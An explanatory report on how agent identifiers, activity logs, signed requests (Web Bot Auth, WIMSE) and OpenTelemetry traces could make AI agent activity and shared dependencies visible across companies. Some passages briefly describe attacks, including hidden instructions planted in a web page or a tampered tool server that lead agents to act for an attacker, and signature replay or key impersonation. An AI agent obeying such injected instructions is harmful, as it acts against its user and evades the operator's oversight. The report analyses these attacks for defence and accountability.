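# Agent identifiers, activity logs and tracing standards as ways to see the AI agent ecosystem

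## What is ecosystem visibility, and who can see what agents do?

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal with little human direction by taking actions such as searching a website, paying a bill or calling another agent. Most current agents consist of a large language model and software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model until the task ends. Agents call models, tools and other agents that belong to different companies, so a single request can pass through several organisations, each of which has records of only its own part.

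Ecosystem visibility means knowing which agents are in use across many organisations, who runs them and what they depend on. Researchers, software vendors and standards bodies have proposed providing it through identifiers that mark an agent's activity, logs of what agents do, and shared formats for connecting one organisation's records with another's.

### A flight booking that crosses three companies

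A user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user ends up with a business-class ticket that nobody can cancel. They cannot tell which of the three agents went wrong, which matters if they want a refund. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) give this example in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft they submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The draft has no formal standing there yet.

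The deployer is the company that runs the user's agent and offers it to the public. A company that serves only the model beneath an agent is also called a deployer. A tool provider runs an outside service that an agent calls, such as a fare database or a payment page. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent has called. Kühlewind and Birkholz treat this as a matter of position, so the airline's agent is a sub-agent in this task but could be the first agent in the next one. The booking agency is both a deployer, because it runs its own agent, and a tool provider, because the user's agent calls it as an outside service.

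| Party | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| User | The request, the agent's report back, the ticket | The messages between the three agents |
| Deployer of the user's agent | The request, its own agent's outputs, the calls to outside services and their replies | How the agency's agent chose the fare, or what it sent to the airline |
| Booking agency | The order as it arrived, its own agent's work, the exchange with the airline | The user's original words, unless the first agent passed them on |
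| Airline | The agency's order and its own agent's handling of it | That somebody, two steps back, asked for something cheap |
| Company serving the model beneath one of the agents | The text going into and out of its model, for this customer and many others | What happened in steps that did not involve its model |

The deployer has the widest view of its own agent because it runs the system, but it may not keep a record of what the agent does. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that a deployer may decide not to collect or store the data that passes through its system, out of respect for users' privacy, and that some companies sell business customers access to models with no logging at all.

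Part of the tool provider's narrow view is deliberate. Under the design rules of the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, a tool server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The full history stays with the application that hosts the agent. This is sensible security, since a fare database does not need the rest of a user's conversation. A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, similarly limits what companies can see of each other's agents. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, it assumes that the other agent is opaque, so the caller gets a card describing that agent, a task number and the states the task passes through, but learns nothing about the agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

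Users often see less of what agents do than they would like. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, four people considered AI agents transparent, three considered them partly transparent and six did not consider them transparent. In the study's survey, 57.9% of respondents wanted persistent information or audit logs. Because these people work with software professionally, the general public probably follows even less of what its agents do. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, treats this gap as a version of an old problem in law and economics, in which someone acting on another person's behalf has information that person lacks.

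Governments see even less of what AI agents do than companies do. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) traces which company in the supply chain holds which information. Application developers and the companies that host the models both receive usage data, but their customers expect confidentiality, and little of that data reaches any public body.

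In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a similar, hypothetical mistake inside one company. An office chatbot passes a travel request to a booking agent but leaves out the departure airport and cabin class. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class fare from the wrong airport. An investigator could find the omission by comparing the two agents' logs. When the agents belong to different companies, each company holds only its own agent's log, which Reid and colleagues call "cross-organisational opacity".

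The three-agent booking is still somewhat ahead of ordinary practice. Reid and colleagues concluded from talks with industry that in mid-2026 organisations rarely designed their agents to coordinate with one another, and tightly restricted most customer-facing agents. In several of the cross-company systems they describe, such as automated negotiation with suppliers, the agent still deals with a human at the other company. But parts of the chain already exist commercially. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks on both sides of a purchase recognise that an agent made it.

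### The definition of visibility and its three measures

Chan and colleagues introduced the idea of visibility in its current form, defining it as information about "where, why, how, and by whom" AI agents are used. They distinguish it from explainability, which concerns why a system produced a particular output. A company could know who runs the booking agent, which services it calls and how many tickets it buys without knowing why the model selected one fare over another. Ecosystem visibility is information about agent use gathered across many organisations.

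Chan and colleagues propose three measures:

- **Agent identifiers** are marks on an agent's requests or outputs which show that an agent, or a particular agent, is involved. With one, the airline would know that software had placed the order, and perhaps whose.
- **Real-time monitoring** is automated checking of activity as it happens, so that the deployer or tool provider can step in. A monitor might hold any purchase above a set price until the user confirms it.
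- **Activity logs** are stored records of selected inputs, outputs and actions, which investigators can consult afterwards.

Monitoring does not require storage. Chan and colleagues compare it with a messaging service, where a filter can delete a harmful message immediately without anyone keeping the chat history. Monitoring without storage is easier to reconcile with privacy, but it leaves no records to examine if a problem is discovered later, and it catches only problems that can be recognised immediately. The business-class ticket might pass every automatic check, since many people buy such tickets.

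The paper considers these measures but does not call for their immediate adoption. Operators can now buy tools that follow their own agents step by step. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) lists LangSmith, AgentOps and Langfuse, but finds that Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents, still offered only a rolling window of recent log entries. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) surveys research on capturing such records, either from within an agent's software or by intercepting the traffic in and out of it. Identifiers have also advanced, through payment schemes like Mastercard's and through Web Bot Auth, a way for agents to identify themselves to websites. Most of these developments serve a single operator or a single transaction. For the open internet, where no shared agreement binds the parties, Reid and colleagues find no widely trusted issuer of agent credentials and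 no working system for monitoring agents as a population.

### Accountability and knowledge of shared dependence

Records of agents can serve two purposes, which are easily confused. One is accountability for a single action. Settling the refund dispute, for example, requires a full record of one booking: what the user asked for, what authority each agent passed to the next, what each agent did and what the airline charged. Kühlewind and Birkholz wrote their draft for this purpose, aiming to link intent, delegation, authorisation and execution in one trail.

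The records have to be detailed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends logging the inputs and outputs of every component, including the model, filters and other supporting software, along with timestamps and identifiers for the session and the model. The records also have to be complete. If the booking agency kept no log, flawless records from the user's deployer and the airline would not help settle the dispute.

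Detailed information about actions is also not enough on its own. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reviewed 63 public documents about agents, including research papers and engineering notes. Forty clearly described how the agent used tools, and 37 clearly described monitoring or traces. But evidence that an agent called a service does not show who authorised the call or whether anyone checked the result.

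The other purpose is to find out where many agents or companies depend on the same system. Suppose a regulator wants to know what would happen if one fare-search service went down for a day. It needs to know from each booking agency whether its agents call the service, how often, and what they do when it fails to respond. It doesn't need passenger names or transcripts. If a fifth of the agencies refuse, data from the rest is still useful, though misleading if the agencies that refused differ from the others in a relevant way. Stein and colleagues give a similar example, in which usage data might reveal that many companies screen job applicants with the same few AI systems, so that a bias in one system would affect an applicant at multiple employers.

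Neither kind of record can replace the other. A regulator can't tell from even a perfect record of one booking how many other bookings relied on the same service, and a count of calls to that service isn't enough to settle a refund. Reid and colleagues treat these as separate problems. To fix a "broken attribution chain", they propose that each company sign the log of its own segment and that a shared identity system join the segments. To close a "population-scale monitoring gap", which can persist even when every company can see everything its own agents do, they propose pooling measurements across all participants.

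Accountability also usually intrudes more on privacy, because it requires records that point to identifiable people, while totals can answer many questions about dependence. Finding common weak points therefore does not require collecting full transcripts.

### Exposure, and why common components matter

Exposure is the amount of activity that would suffer if a given model, tool or provider failed or misbehaved. For the fare-search service, it might be the number of bookings per day that depend on it. A dependency graph is a map whose points are organisations, agents, models and tools, and whose arrows show which relies on which. In the flight booking, arrows run from the user's agent to its model and the agency's agent, and from the agency's agent to its own model and the airline's agent. With thousands of tasks on one map, a great many arrows would lead to some points, and joined records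 would let somebody measure how much activity depends on each.

Some of this dependence is invisible to the companies that have it. A deployer might choose an unusual model supplier to avoid sharing its competitors' failures, but if the booking agency's agent runs on the competitors' model, the deployer still depends on that model indirectly. Reid and colleagues expect this to be common, since companies tend to buy from the same few providers, and a company can observe its partners' choices only if a shared agreement obliges them to disclose those choices. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring agents, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make up 80% of the market for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which most agents run.

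Agencies that share a model are more likely to fail at the same time. Suppose each of ten booking agencies has a one-in-a-hundred chance, on any given day, of an agent failure that halts its bookings. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten stop on the same day is one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten stop only when a model they share stops, the chance is one in a hundred. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so an agency can't see the difference in its own error rate. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) puts the correlation between failures of agents on one base model near one, and concludes that a firm should add up its agents' potential losses in full, without reducing the total because it has many agents.

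Models also fail in ways that are harder to spot than an outage. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes how a single malicious prompt or unusual case can cause every agent on the same model to fail at once, and how their agreement can then make the wrong answer look reliable. Agents can share components other than models, and the financial-stability paper proposes that firms also list prompt templates, tool definitions and the document collections that agents consult in their inventories of shared dependencies. Reid and colleagues sketch a case in which an attacker tampers with a popular community-run tool server, and within hours the same hidden instructions are running in agents at dozens of organisations that have no dealings with one another. The operator of such a server does not know in advance who will connect to it.

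A map of named suppliers would probably reveal the most obvious danger, a provider whose failure would stop everyone. It would be less useful for finding models from different companies that make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a test of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studied language-model agents trading in a simplified market. When the agents received adversarial information, their participation produced five to seven times as much tracking error (how far results stray from a benchmark) as random noise alone, because they failed together. Spreading the agents over more providers did not address what the paper identifies as the main cause, the assumptions the models share. Real markets might dampen the effect or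 amplify it. If the finding carries over, a dependency graph that records only who buys from whom will understate how much can fail together. Regulators would then also need the audits the paper calls for, which test whether the models in use make the same mistakes at the same time.

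## What does an agent identifier say, and how can it be checked?

Drawing a dependency graph requires knowing which agent made each call. In the flight booking, the airline's website normally receives a request from an internet address, with a line of text naming the software that sent it. The software's author can make that line say anything. An agent identifier would give the airline something it can check. Proposals range from identifiers that show only that some AI agent placed the order to ones that lead to the customer, the deployer and the model.

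### Three design choices

When Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers in *Visibility into AI Agents*, they left three choices open to whoever builds them.

One question is which outputs carry the identifier. An image can carry a watermark, and a request to an online service can carry a header, a labelled line sent with it. Headers are easy to add, but a determined user can often remove a watermark. The choice may also depend on the stakes. Chan and colleagues suggest marking significant outputs, such as purchases, or requests for computing power above some threshold. The user's agent might then identify itself when it orders the ticket but not during the forty fare searches before that. This would help with the refund dispute, but it would hide most of the agent's use of the fare-search service, which a regulator studying shared dependence would want to count.

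Designers also have to decide who can see the identifier. In a payment, that could be the bank, the merchant, the company that runs the bank's software interface, or some combination of them. Other agents may also need to see it, since some problems arise only when several agents interact.

The remaining choice is whether the identifier points to one particular agent or shows only that some agent is involved. A general identifier is enough to warn people that they are dealing with software and to gather rough statistics on how much agents do in high-risk settings. An investigator needs one that points to the particular agent, which is harder to build because, without cryptographic protection, another agent could copy it.

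### What an agent card contains

An identifier can be a meaningless string of characters. Chan and colleagues call the information attached to it an agent card and sort the card's possible contents into three groups. The right-hand column below shows what each group would add to a dependency graph.

| Subject | Possible contents | Use in a dependency graph |
|---|---|---|
| The underlying system | Test results, past incidents, training methods, the models and components it builds on | Shows which agents share a base model or component |
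| The specific instance | Who or what started it, its goal, the tools it can reach, its permissions, its lifetime, the sector it works in, how easily humans can oversee it | Shows which services it may call and which agent, if any, created it |
| The responsible parties | The user, the developers, the company supplying the computing power, the tool providers, people the agent has dealt with | Shows which companies stand behind many agents at once |

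Few agents would need all of this. A fuller card is more intrusive for the user and takes more work to compile and read, so Chan and colleagues suggest matching the amount of detail to the risk of the activity.

The groups also go out of date at different speeds. A developer can describe the underlying system once per version, but an agent's goal and tools may change from one task to the next. Even the system description is easy to neglect. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that OpenAI had released several new versions of its GPT-4 model by April 2024 without updating the document that described it. An agent card linked to that document would have been wrong even though nobody had lied.

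### Identifying one session, and the person behind it

*IDs for AI Systems* works out what the most specific option would involve, which is identifying each instance, roughly one user's chat session with one system. Two sessions with the same model can behave quite differently because their users gave different instructions or because an attacker has hijacked one. The proposed identifier has one part for the system and one for the instance, much as a car has a model name and its own number plate.

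A deployer would need rules for when to issue a new identifier. If a user reopens a saved conversation, the paper tentatively suggests keeping the old identifier, since the earlier history may explain what the instance does next. If a user asks for a second version of an answer and then continues both conversations, each gets its own identifier, with a link back to their common ancestor. If a customer fine-tunes the model (trains it further on their own examples), the system part of the identifier should change, because the model may now behave differently.

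To be verifiable, such an identifier has to withstand three attacks. Someone might alter it in transit, forge one in another company's name, or attach a genuine one to a different instance. The paper argues that existing technology can deal with all three. Encrypted connections prevent alteration, digital signatures prevent forgery, and standards for recording the origin of media can bind an identifier to a particular output. The paper offers these as illustrations and does not build or test the system.

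Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, distinguish an agent's identifier from identity binding and certification, which people often expect an identifier to provide. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company that can be held legally responsible for it. Certification is a statement by somebody, such as an auditor, about the agent's properties, such as which tools it can reach or how much it may do without approval. The identifier can hold or point to both. Identity binding need not make anybody's name public. Other drivers can see a car's number plate, for example, but only the registry has the owner's name. Similarly, a trusted intermediary could hold the names of agents' users and release them when a court or an injured party has good grounds to ask.

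The most concrete design for linking an agent to its user comes from South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. They extend OpenID Connect, the standard behind many of the buttons that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. The user logs in to an identity provider, a company that vouches for who they are, and registers the agent there. Three tokens, which are small signed files, then do the work:

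- The **user's ID token** is the one that existing logins already use.
- The **agent-ID token** describes the agent. It can hold a bare identifier or something close to a full agent card.
- The **delegation token** is new. The user signs it, and it refers to the other two tokens, sets out what the agent may do and gives an expiry time. It can also include an address where services can log what the agent did.

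A service that trusts the identity provider checks that the tokens are genuine and belong together before it lets the agent act.

South and colleagues give a medical example of why the token should state the agent's limits. A doctor's agent can read only text. It logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials, and the portal treats it as able to use everything a doctor could, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent's diagnosis leaves out the video, and the doctor overlooks the standard warning at the bottom. If the token had stated the limitation, the portal could have asked for a human to review the video.

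One weakness of the scheme is that many checks go through a central identity provider, which could record where a user's agents go. South and colleagues discuss an alternative, the verifiable credential, which lets the agent reveal only the facts a service needs and does not depend on a single provider. Expiry and cancellation of these credentials would need more work to run as smoothly at large scale as they do under OpenID Connect, so South and colleagues expect most organisations to use a mix of the two.

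### How a website checks a signed request

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) explains why the usual ways for websites to recognise automated visitors work badly. The line of text naming the sender of a request is easy to fake. Internet addresses are better, but many agents run on rented cloud machines, so the address belongs to the cloud company and reveals little about the customer. An agent and a website could agree on a password, but the agent would then need a separate arrangement with every site it visits.

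Their draft proposes digital signatures instead. The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group adopted it on 1 September 2026, according to the IETF's history of the document, and it is still a work in progress. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up many websites, and Major works at Google.

A digital signature needs a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and signs with it, and anyone who has the public key can check the signature but cannot make one. If the user's agent visits the airline's website directly, the process runs like this:

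1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a file on its own web domain, at a location that the standard reserves for the purpose.
2. When the agent makes a request, its software adds the operator's web address, the time, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the public key. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours.
3. The software signs these items together with the airline's domain name, and sends the signature with the request.
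4. The airline's server reads the operator's address, fetches the key file from it over an encrypted connection, and finds the key that matches the fingerprint. It keeps a copy of the file for later requests.
5. The server uses that key to check that the signature fits the request it received and has not expired.
6. The airline decides what to do. It might allow the request, limit how many the agent can make, or turn it away.

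The main attraction of the design is that the airline and the operator need no earlier contact. The operator's address is unverified until the server has fetched the file and found a matching key, and under the draft, websites must not base any policy on the address before then.

The check can also be inconclusive. An earlier version of the draft, which Meunier and Major published in June 2026, distinguishes requests that are verified, invalid and unverified. A request is unverified if, for instance, the server holding the key file is down. Websites should distinguish unverified requests from invalid ones, because otherwise one operator's outage would make all its genuine agents look like forgeries. A missing signature proves nothing either way, since most web traffic has none.

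The draft requires servers to store each key together with the address it came from. Otherwise, an attacker could impersonate a reputable travel company. The attacker would publish a key on its own domain and, once the airline's server had saved it, send a request signed with that key but giving the travel company's address. A server that looked only for a matching key would accept the signature and attribute the attacker's actions to the travel company. The travel company could not prevent this, because the server would never check the company's key file.

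The signature only has to cover the website's domain name, not the page, the type of request or its contents. Somebody who got hold of a signed fare search could attach its signature to a different request to the same airline, such as an order, until the signature expired. Agents can prevent this by signing more of the request, which the draft encourages but does not require. A minimal signature would therefore give an airline poor evidence in a dispute about what an agent bought.

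If a key is stolen, the operator can delete the key from its file, but websites with a saved copy will keep accepting it until they next refresh that copy. The draft has no faster way to cancel a key.

### Workload credentials

Web Bot Auth is for parties that have never dealt with each other. Inside a company or between partners, an agent is one of thousands of programs, which usually carry credentials from an issuer that everyone involved trusts. The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) group is writing standards for this approach. A workload is running software, such as the booking agency's agent or the payment service it calls.

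*WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures* (Salowey and Sheffer, 2026) defines one of the methods, which uses the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth. The method uses a credential called the Workload Identity Token (Sheffer, 2026). The issuer signs the token, which contains the workload's name, an expiry time and the workload's public key. The workload then signs each request with the matching private key. A service that receives the request checks the issuer's signature on the token, then uses the public key in the token to check the signature on the request.

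This protects against a common kind of theft. Many online credentials can be used by anyone who holds them, but somebody who copies a Workload Identity Token out of a log file cannot use it without the private key. Issuers also give the tokens short lives and replace them automatically, so a thief who obtained the key as well would have little time to use it. The signature is on the request itself, so it still protects the request when intermediate servers decrypt the traffic and pass it on, which is common in large companies.

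Under Web Bot Auth, the operator vouches for itself by publishing its own key, whereas under WIMSE an issuer vouches for the workload. A WIMSE credential is therefore useful only to services that trust its issuer. The agency and the airline could agree to accept each other's issuers, but companies that have never dealt with each other would probably have no issuer they both trust.

### Software, instances and sub-agents

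This leaves open what the credential should name. Suppose the booking agency's agent starts a sub-agent to pay the airline. The credential could name the software, which is the same for every customer of the agency. It could identify the running instance that is paying, the instance that started it, or the customer whose money is being spent.

This problem came up in November 2026 at the IETF 127 meeting in San Francisco, where the WIMSE group held a joint session with the group responsible for OAuth, the standard for letting one online service act on a user's account at another. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the session examined the assumptions behind OAuth's identifiers for client software. Flanagan thinks people in the field have often been vague about whether such an identifier means a piece of software or one running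 instance of it. The vagueness did little harm with a calendar app, since every copy does much the same thing, but it matters more with agents, whose behaviour depends on what each user has asked for and what each instance has read.

Web Bot Auth mostly identifies software, or the company running it. Web Bot Auth advises against keys that belong to individual people, and recommends separate keys and key files for agents that an operator wants websites to tell apart. All the agency's customers would therefore look the same to the airline. This is good for their privacy and adequate for limiting traffic. But if an attacker hijacked one customer's session, the airline could not use the signature to block that session without also blocking the agency's other customers.

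*IDs for AI Systems* proposes giving each sub-agent its own identifier, linked to the agent that created it. In the paper's example, a user's agent starts several sub-agents, possibly through different deployers, to make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's identifier with the call. When victims complain, the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. The paper notes that police could often trace the callers through their internet addresses anyway, so identifiers would mainly save time. The scammer could also choose a deployer that does not issue identifiers. Even if the deployer does issue them, a user can break the link by copying text from one session into a new one.

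Commonly used credentials do not provide such links. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, an OAuth token cannot connect a sub-agent's activity to the agent that created it, or one agent's activity across services. A newer kind of token names the user and the agent acting for them in separate fields, so a service can tell them apart. But *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards in this area, found no widely deployed token format that carries a verifiable delegation chain, the ordered list of parties through which authority passed.

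Adding signatures does not solve this. In an example from the June draft of Web Bot Auth, Alice's agent fetches a web page through a browser that another company runs, and both the agent and the browser sign the request. The website can establish that the browser forwarded a request containing the agent's signature, but not whether Alice's agent authorised the browser to act for it.

Flanagan argues that the right information depends on what the service needs it for, and that some questions about sub-agents are not about identity. For example, the name of the software does not show whether the sub-agent may spend the customer's money. The airline can also confirm that the sub-agent may spend up to $400 without knowing whose money it is.

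For the payment, a workable arrangement might be to send the airline the name of the software, proof of the spending limit and a reference number that changes with every order. The agency would keep a record of which instance, parent agent and customer each number stands for, and would disclose it in a dispute. The changing number would also make it harder for companies to track customers across purchases. This arrangement would not be enough for a study of shared dependence, because researchers would need to know the model and the outside services.

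### How many agents identify themselves

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 prominent agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that most do not disclose by default, to users or third parties, that they are AI.

The researchers assessed 95 candidates against their criteria as of 31 December 2025. An agent had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own, work from loosely worded goals and change things in its environment. It had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills and suitable for general tasks. It also needed some sign of importance, such as heavy search traffic or a developer worth at least $1 billion. The 30 that passed are 12 chat applications with tools, 5 agents that operate a browser or a computer, and 13 platforms for automating office work.

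Each agent's entry has 45 fields. One group of fields describes how the agent interacts with the rest of the ecosystem, covering the ways it identifies itself and how it behaves on websites. The team found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, and the gaps were most common in this group and the one on safety and evaluation. The team gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 provided substantive comments.

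These figures describe what developers have documented. The Index did not test the agents, so some may send identifiers that their developers never mentioned in public. It also counts products rather than traffic, so if the few agents that identify themselves are the busiest, a larger share of requests to websites could be identified than the finding suggests. It leaves out agents that companies use only internally and specialised ones, such as those that only write code. Its cut-off date fell eight months before the IETF working group adopted the current Web Bot Auth draft, so more agents may identify themselves now. Still, these are some of the best-known agents on the market, from companies that could easily add a header.

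### Catalogues and published agent cards

Agents need published descriptions to find each other. Unlike an identifier, which arrives with a request, a description can be read beforehand. Under A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, an operator publishes a file called an agent card on its web domain. The card lists the agent's name, version, provider, skills, accepted formats and login method. The operator can sign the card so that readers can detect changes.

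The A2A card is much narrower than the agent card Chan and colleagues described, although it has the same name. It is meant to help another agent decide whether and how to call the agent it describes. The booking agency's A2A card could state that its agent finds and books flights, and the user's agent would need little else. The standard fields do not cover the model behind the agent, the tools it uses or the other agents it calls.

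Catalogues gather many descriptions in one place. Staufer and colleagues mention AIAgentsList.com, which lists more than 600 products. Meunier and Major refer to a proposed Web Bot Auth registry that would list the addresses of operators' key files, so that a website could look up known agents in advance. The proposed Agent Name Service would let software look up agents by name, much as browsers look up websites.

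A catalogue compiled for research can show more about what agents depend on than one compiled for customers. The AI Agent Index, which has a card for each agent, records the underlying models, so it could report that nearly all 30 agents rely on just three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini. The standard fields of A2A cards don't provide enough information to work this out. The drawbacks of the index are that seven of its authors had to fill in the fields by hand and that it describes the agents on a single date.

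Only a few additional fields would be needed to make published cards useful for the same purpose:

- the model and its version, and the company that serves it
- the tools and outside agents that the agent calls in normal operation
- the cloud provider it runs on
- what it switches to if any of these fail

With these, somebody could automatically draw most of the arrows in a dependency graph, but the arrows would have no weights. A card can show that the booking agency's agent is able to call a certain fare-search service, but not whether it does so twice a day or for every customer. Exposure depends on how often the agent calls the service, and measuring that requires records of actual calls.

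### What a verified identifier proves

Under Meunier and Major's draft, a valid signature shows a website that someone who holds a key published at a certain web address signed the covered parts of the message. If the same address appears again next week, the website can treat the sender as the same party. The signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anybody authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can switch to a new address. The draft is not designed to prevent this, because it is meant for honest operators that want websites to recognise them.

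It also doesn't show which model is running. The booking agency could replace one supplier's model with another's and keep signing with the same key. A signed agent card would only partly help, because its signature proves who made the statement, not that the statement is true. *IDs for AI Systems* makes the same distinction between verifiable and accurate identifiers, and suggests regular audits to check their contents.

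A signature also reveals little about behaviour. Suppose the agent reads a web page with hidden instructions from an attacker and orders a ticket for a stranger. The agent's software signs that order like any other, and the airline's check succeeds. *IDs for AI Systems* describes a hypothetical auditor who inspects an agent's history for such attacks and attaches a certificate if there are none, but the auditor would have to read everything the user and the agent had exchanged.

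Certificates can also mislead. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes how TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often skipped the checks it claimed to make. A 2009 study by Edelman found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without it, apparently because the seal appealed most to sites that had trouble earning trust in other ways. The same could happen with agents if certificates are easy to get and nobody supervises the companies that issue them.

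Verified identifiers would be good evidence of how many of an airline's orders come from each operator's agents, at least for the agents that sign their requests. To know how many of those orders would stop if a particular model failed, the airline has to rely on what operators declare about which models their agents use, unless the companies that serve the models can confirm those declarations from their own records.

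## What does a trace of an agent's work record?

Many companies already use distributed tracing to record the calls their ordinary software makes, so that engineers can see why a page loaded slowly or where a payment failed. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose tracing software works with many vendors' monitoring products, has been extending the technique to AI agents.

### Spans and traces

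A span records one timed operation, such as a database query. It has a name, a start time, an end time and attributes, which are labelled values such as `server.address = example.com`. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* gives the example of somebody loading a web page. The request passes through a gateway, a backend service and a database, and each step produces a span. Together the spans form a trace, which records the request's path.

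Every span has its own identifier and a trace identifier that it shares with the other spans from the same request. Every span except the first, called the root, also has the identifier of its parent, the span for the operation that triggered it. Software can use these identifiers to rebuild the whole tree, even when the spans come from machines in different data centres.

OpenTelemetry's *Traces* describes the parts of the system, which work together roughly like this:

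1. A program receives a request, and a tracing library inside the program opens a span. If the request came with a trace identifier, the library reuses it and records the sender's span as the parent. Otherwise it starts a new trace.
2. When the program calls another service, the library opens a child span and sends the trace identifier and the child's own identifier along with the call.
3. When the operation ends, the library records the time and any error, and closes the span.
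4. An exporter sends the finished spans to a monitoring product, often through a Collector, a separate program that gathers spans from many sources and can discard some of them.
5. The monitoring product stores the spans and usually draws each trace as a chart of nested bars.

Spans also come in several kinds. A client span records an outgoing call to another service, a server span records how that service handles the call, and an internal span records work inside one program. Client spans matter most for a dependency graph because each one records the use of something outside the program.

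Work that starts later can get its own trace. If the agency queues orders and issues the tickets overnight, a developer can link a ticket's trace to the order's trace, but links are optional. Without one, the ticket appears unconnected to the order.

An ordinary log is a list of timestamped messages. Suppose the booking agency's log shows that a fare search timed out at 14:02:07, when forty bookings were in progress. The message may not show which customer was waiting. A span for the same search would include the booking's trace identifier and show which step started the search. A stored trace is one kind of activity log, although by default it holds very little of what the user and the agent wrote.

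### Shared names for what agents do

OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions set standard names for the data in a trace, so people who have never worked together can write tracing code for different libraries and still produce records in the same form (OpenTelemetry, 2026). Without shared names, one programmer might label the model's name `model` and another `llm_id`, making it hard to count calls across both programs.

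The conventions for generative AI give each span an operation name. Five of these cover most of what an agent does:

- **`create_agent`** sets up an agent, usually on a remote service.
- **`invoke_agent`** runs an agent.
- **`chat`** sends messages to a model and receives its reply.
- **`execute_tool`** runs a tool.
- **`retrieval`** searches a store of documents or other data.

A later version added `invoke_workflow` and separated calls to remote agents from calls to agents inside the same program, according to Greptime (2026), a database vendor.

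Each field has a requirement level. Every span of a given type must have its required fields. It must also have a conditionally required field when the condition holds, for example when the information is available. Software should normally fill in recommended fields but may leave them out. It fills in opt-in fields only if the operator turns them on. The table gives the levels as of April 2026, from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

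| Field | Contents | Requirement level |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | The operation, such as `chat` | Required |
| `gen_ai.provider.name` | The company or service that supplies the model | Required |
| `gen_ai.agent.id` | An identifier for the agent | Conditionally required on agent spans, if applicable |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | The model that the program asked for | Conditionally required, if available |
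| `gen_ai.response.model` | The model that replied | Recommended on `chat` and `invoke_agent` |
| `server.address` | The address of the server that the program called | Recommended, though on `invoke_agent` only for calls to another program |
| `gen_ai.data_source.id` | The data source that the agent consults | Conditionally required on `invoke_agent`, if applicable |
| `gen_ai.input.messages` and `gen_ai.output.messages` | The prompts and the answers | Opt-in |
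| `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | The tools available to the model | Opt-in |

Only the operation and the provider are always required. The server address is often the best evidence of where a request went, but software may omit it. The list of fields for `chat` has no agent identifier, so an analyst has to follow the parent identifiers up the trace to find out which agent used a model.

### A booking traced inside one company

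Suppose the booking agency's agent receives an order. It looks up the agency's fare rules, asks a model what to search for, calls a fare-search tool, and asks the model to choose a fare. The agency's software would produce five spans, all with the same trace identifier. The agency buys model access from HostCo, which serves models made by others. Every name here except `openai` is fictional.

| Span | Parent | Seconds | Main fields |
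|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `invoke_agent fare-booker` | None | 0.0 to 9.4 | `gen_ai.agent.id = agent_41`, `gen_ai.provider.name = openai`, `gen_ai.data_source.id = fare-rules` |
| 2. `retrieval fare-rules` | 1 | 0.1 to 0.4 | `server.address = search.agency.example` |
| 3. `chat atlas-3` | 1 | 0.4 to 2.6 | `gen_ai.provider.name = openai`, `gen_ai.request.model = atlas-3`, `gen_ai.response.model = atlas-3-0914`, `server.address = models.hostco.example` |
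| 4. `execute_tool search_fares` | 1 | 2.6 to 6.9 | `gen_ai.tool.name = search_fares`, `server.address = tools.faresearch.example` |
| 5. `chat atlas-3` | 1 | 6.9 to 9.3 | As span 3, but with `gen_ai.response.model = atlas-3-1002` |

Spans 3 and 5 produce an arrow from the agent to the atlas-3 model and another to HostCo, whose servers answered. Span 4 produces an arrow to the fare-search company, and span 2 produces one to the agency's own search server.

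The trace also shows how much the agent uses each service, which agent cards do not. This booking used the model twice and the fare search once, and the fare search took 4.3 of the 9.4 seconds. If the agency handles 20,000 bookings a day and 19,000 of the traces include a call to the fare-search company, up to 19,000 bookings a day depend on that company.

The true figure could be lower, because a call shows that the agent used a service but not whether the agent needed it. The agent might have a second fare-search company it could use instead. In traces from a day when the first company was down, span 4 would have an error status, and the next span would show whether the agent tried another company or gave up.

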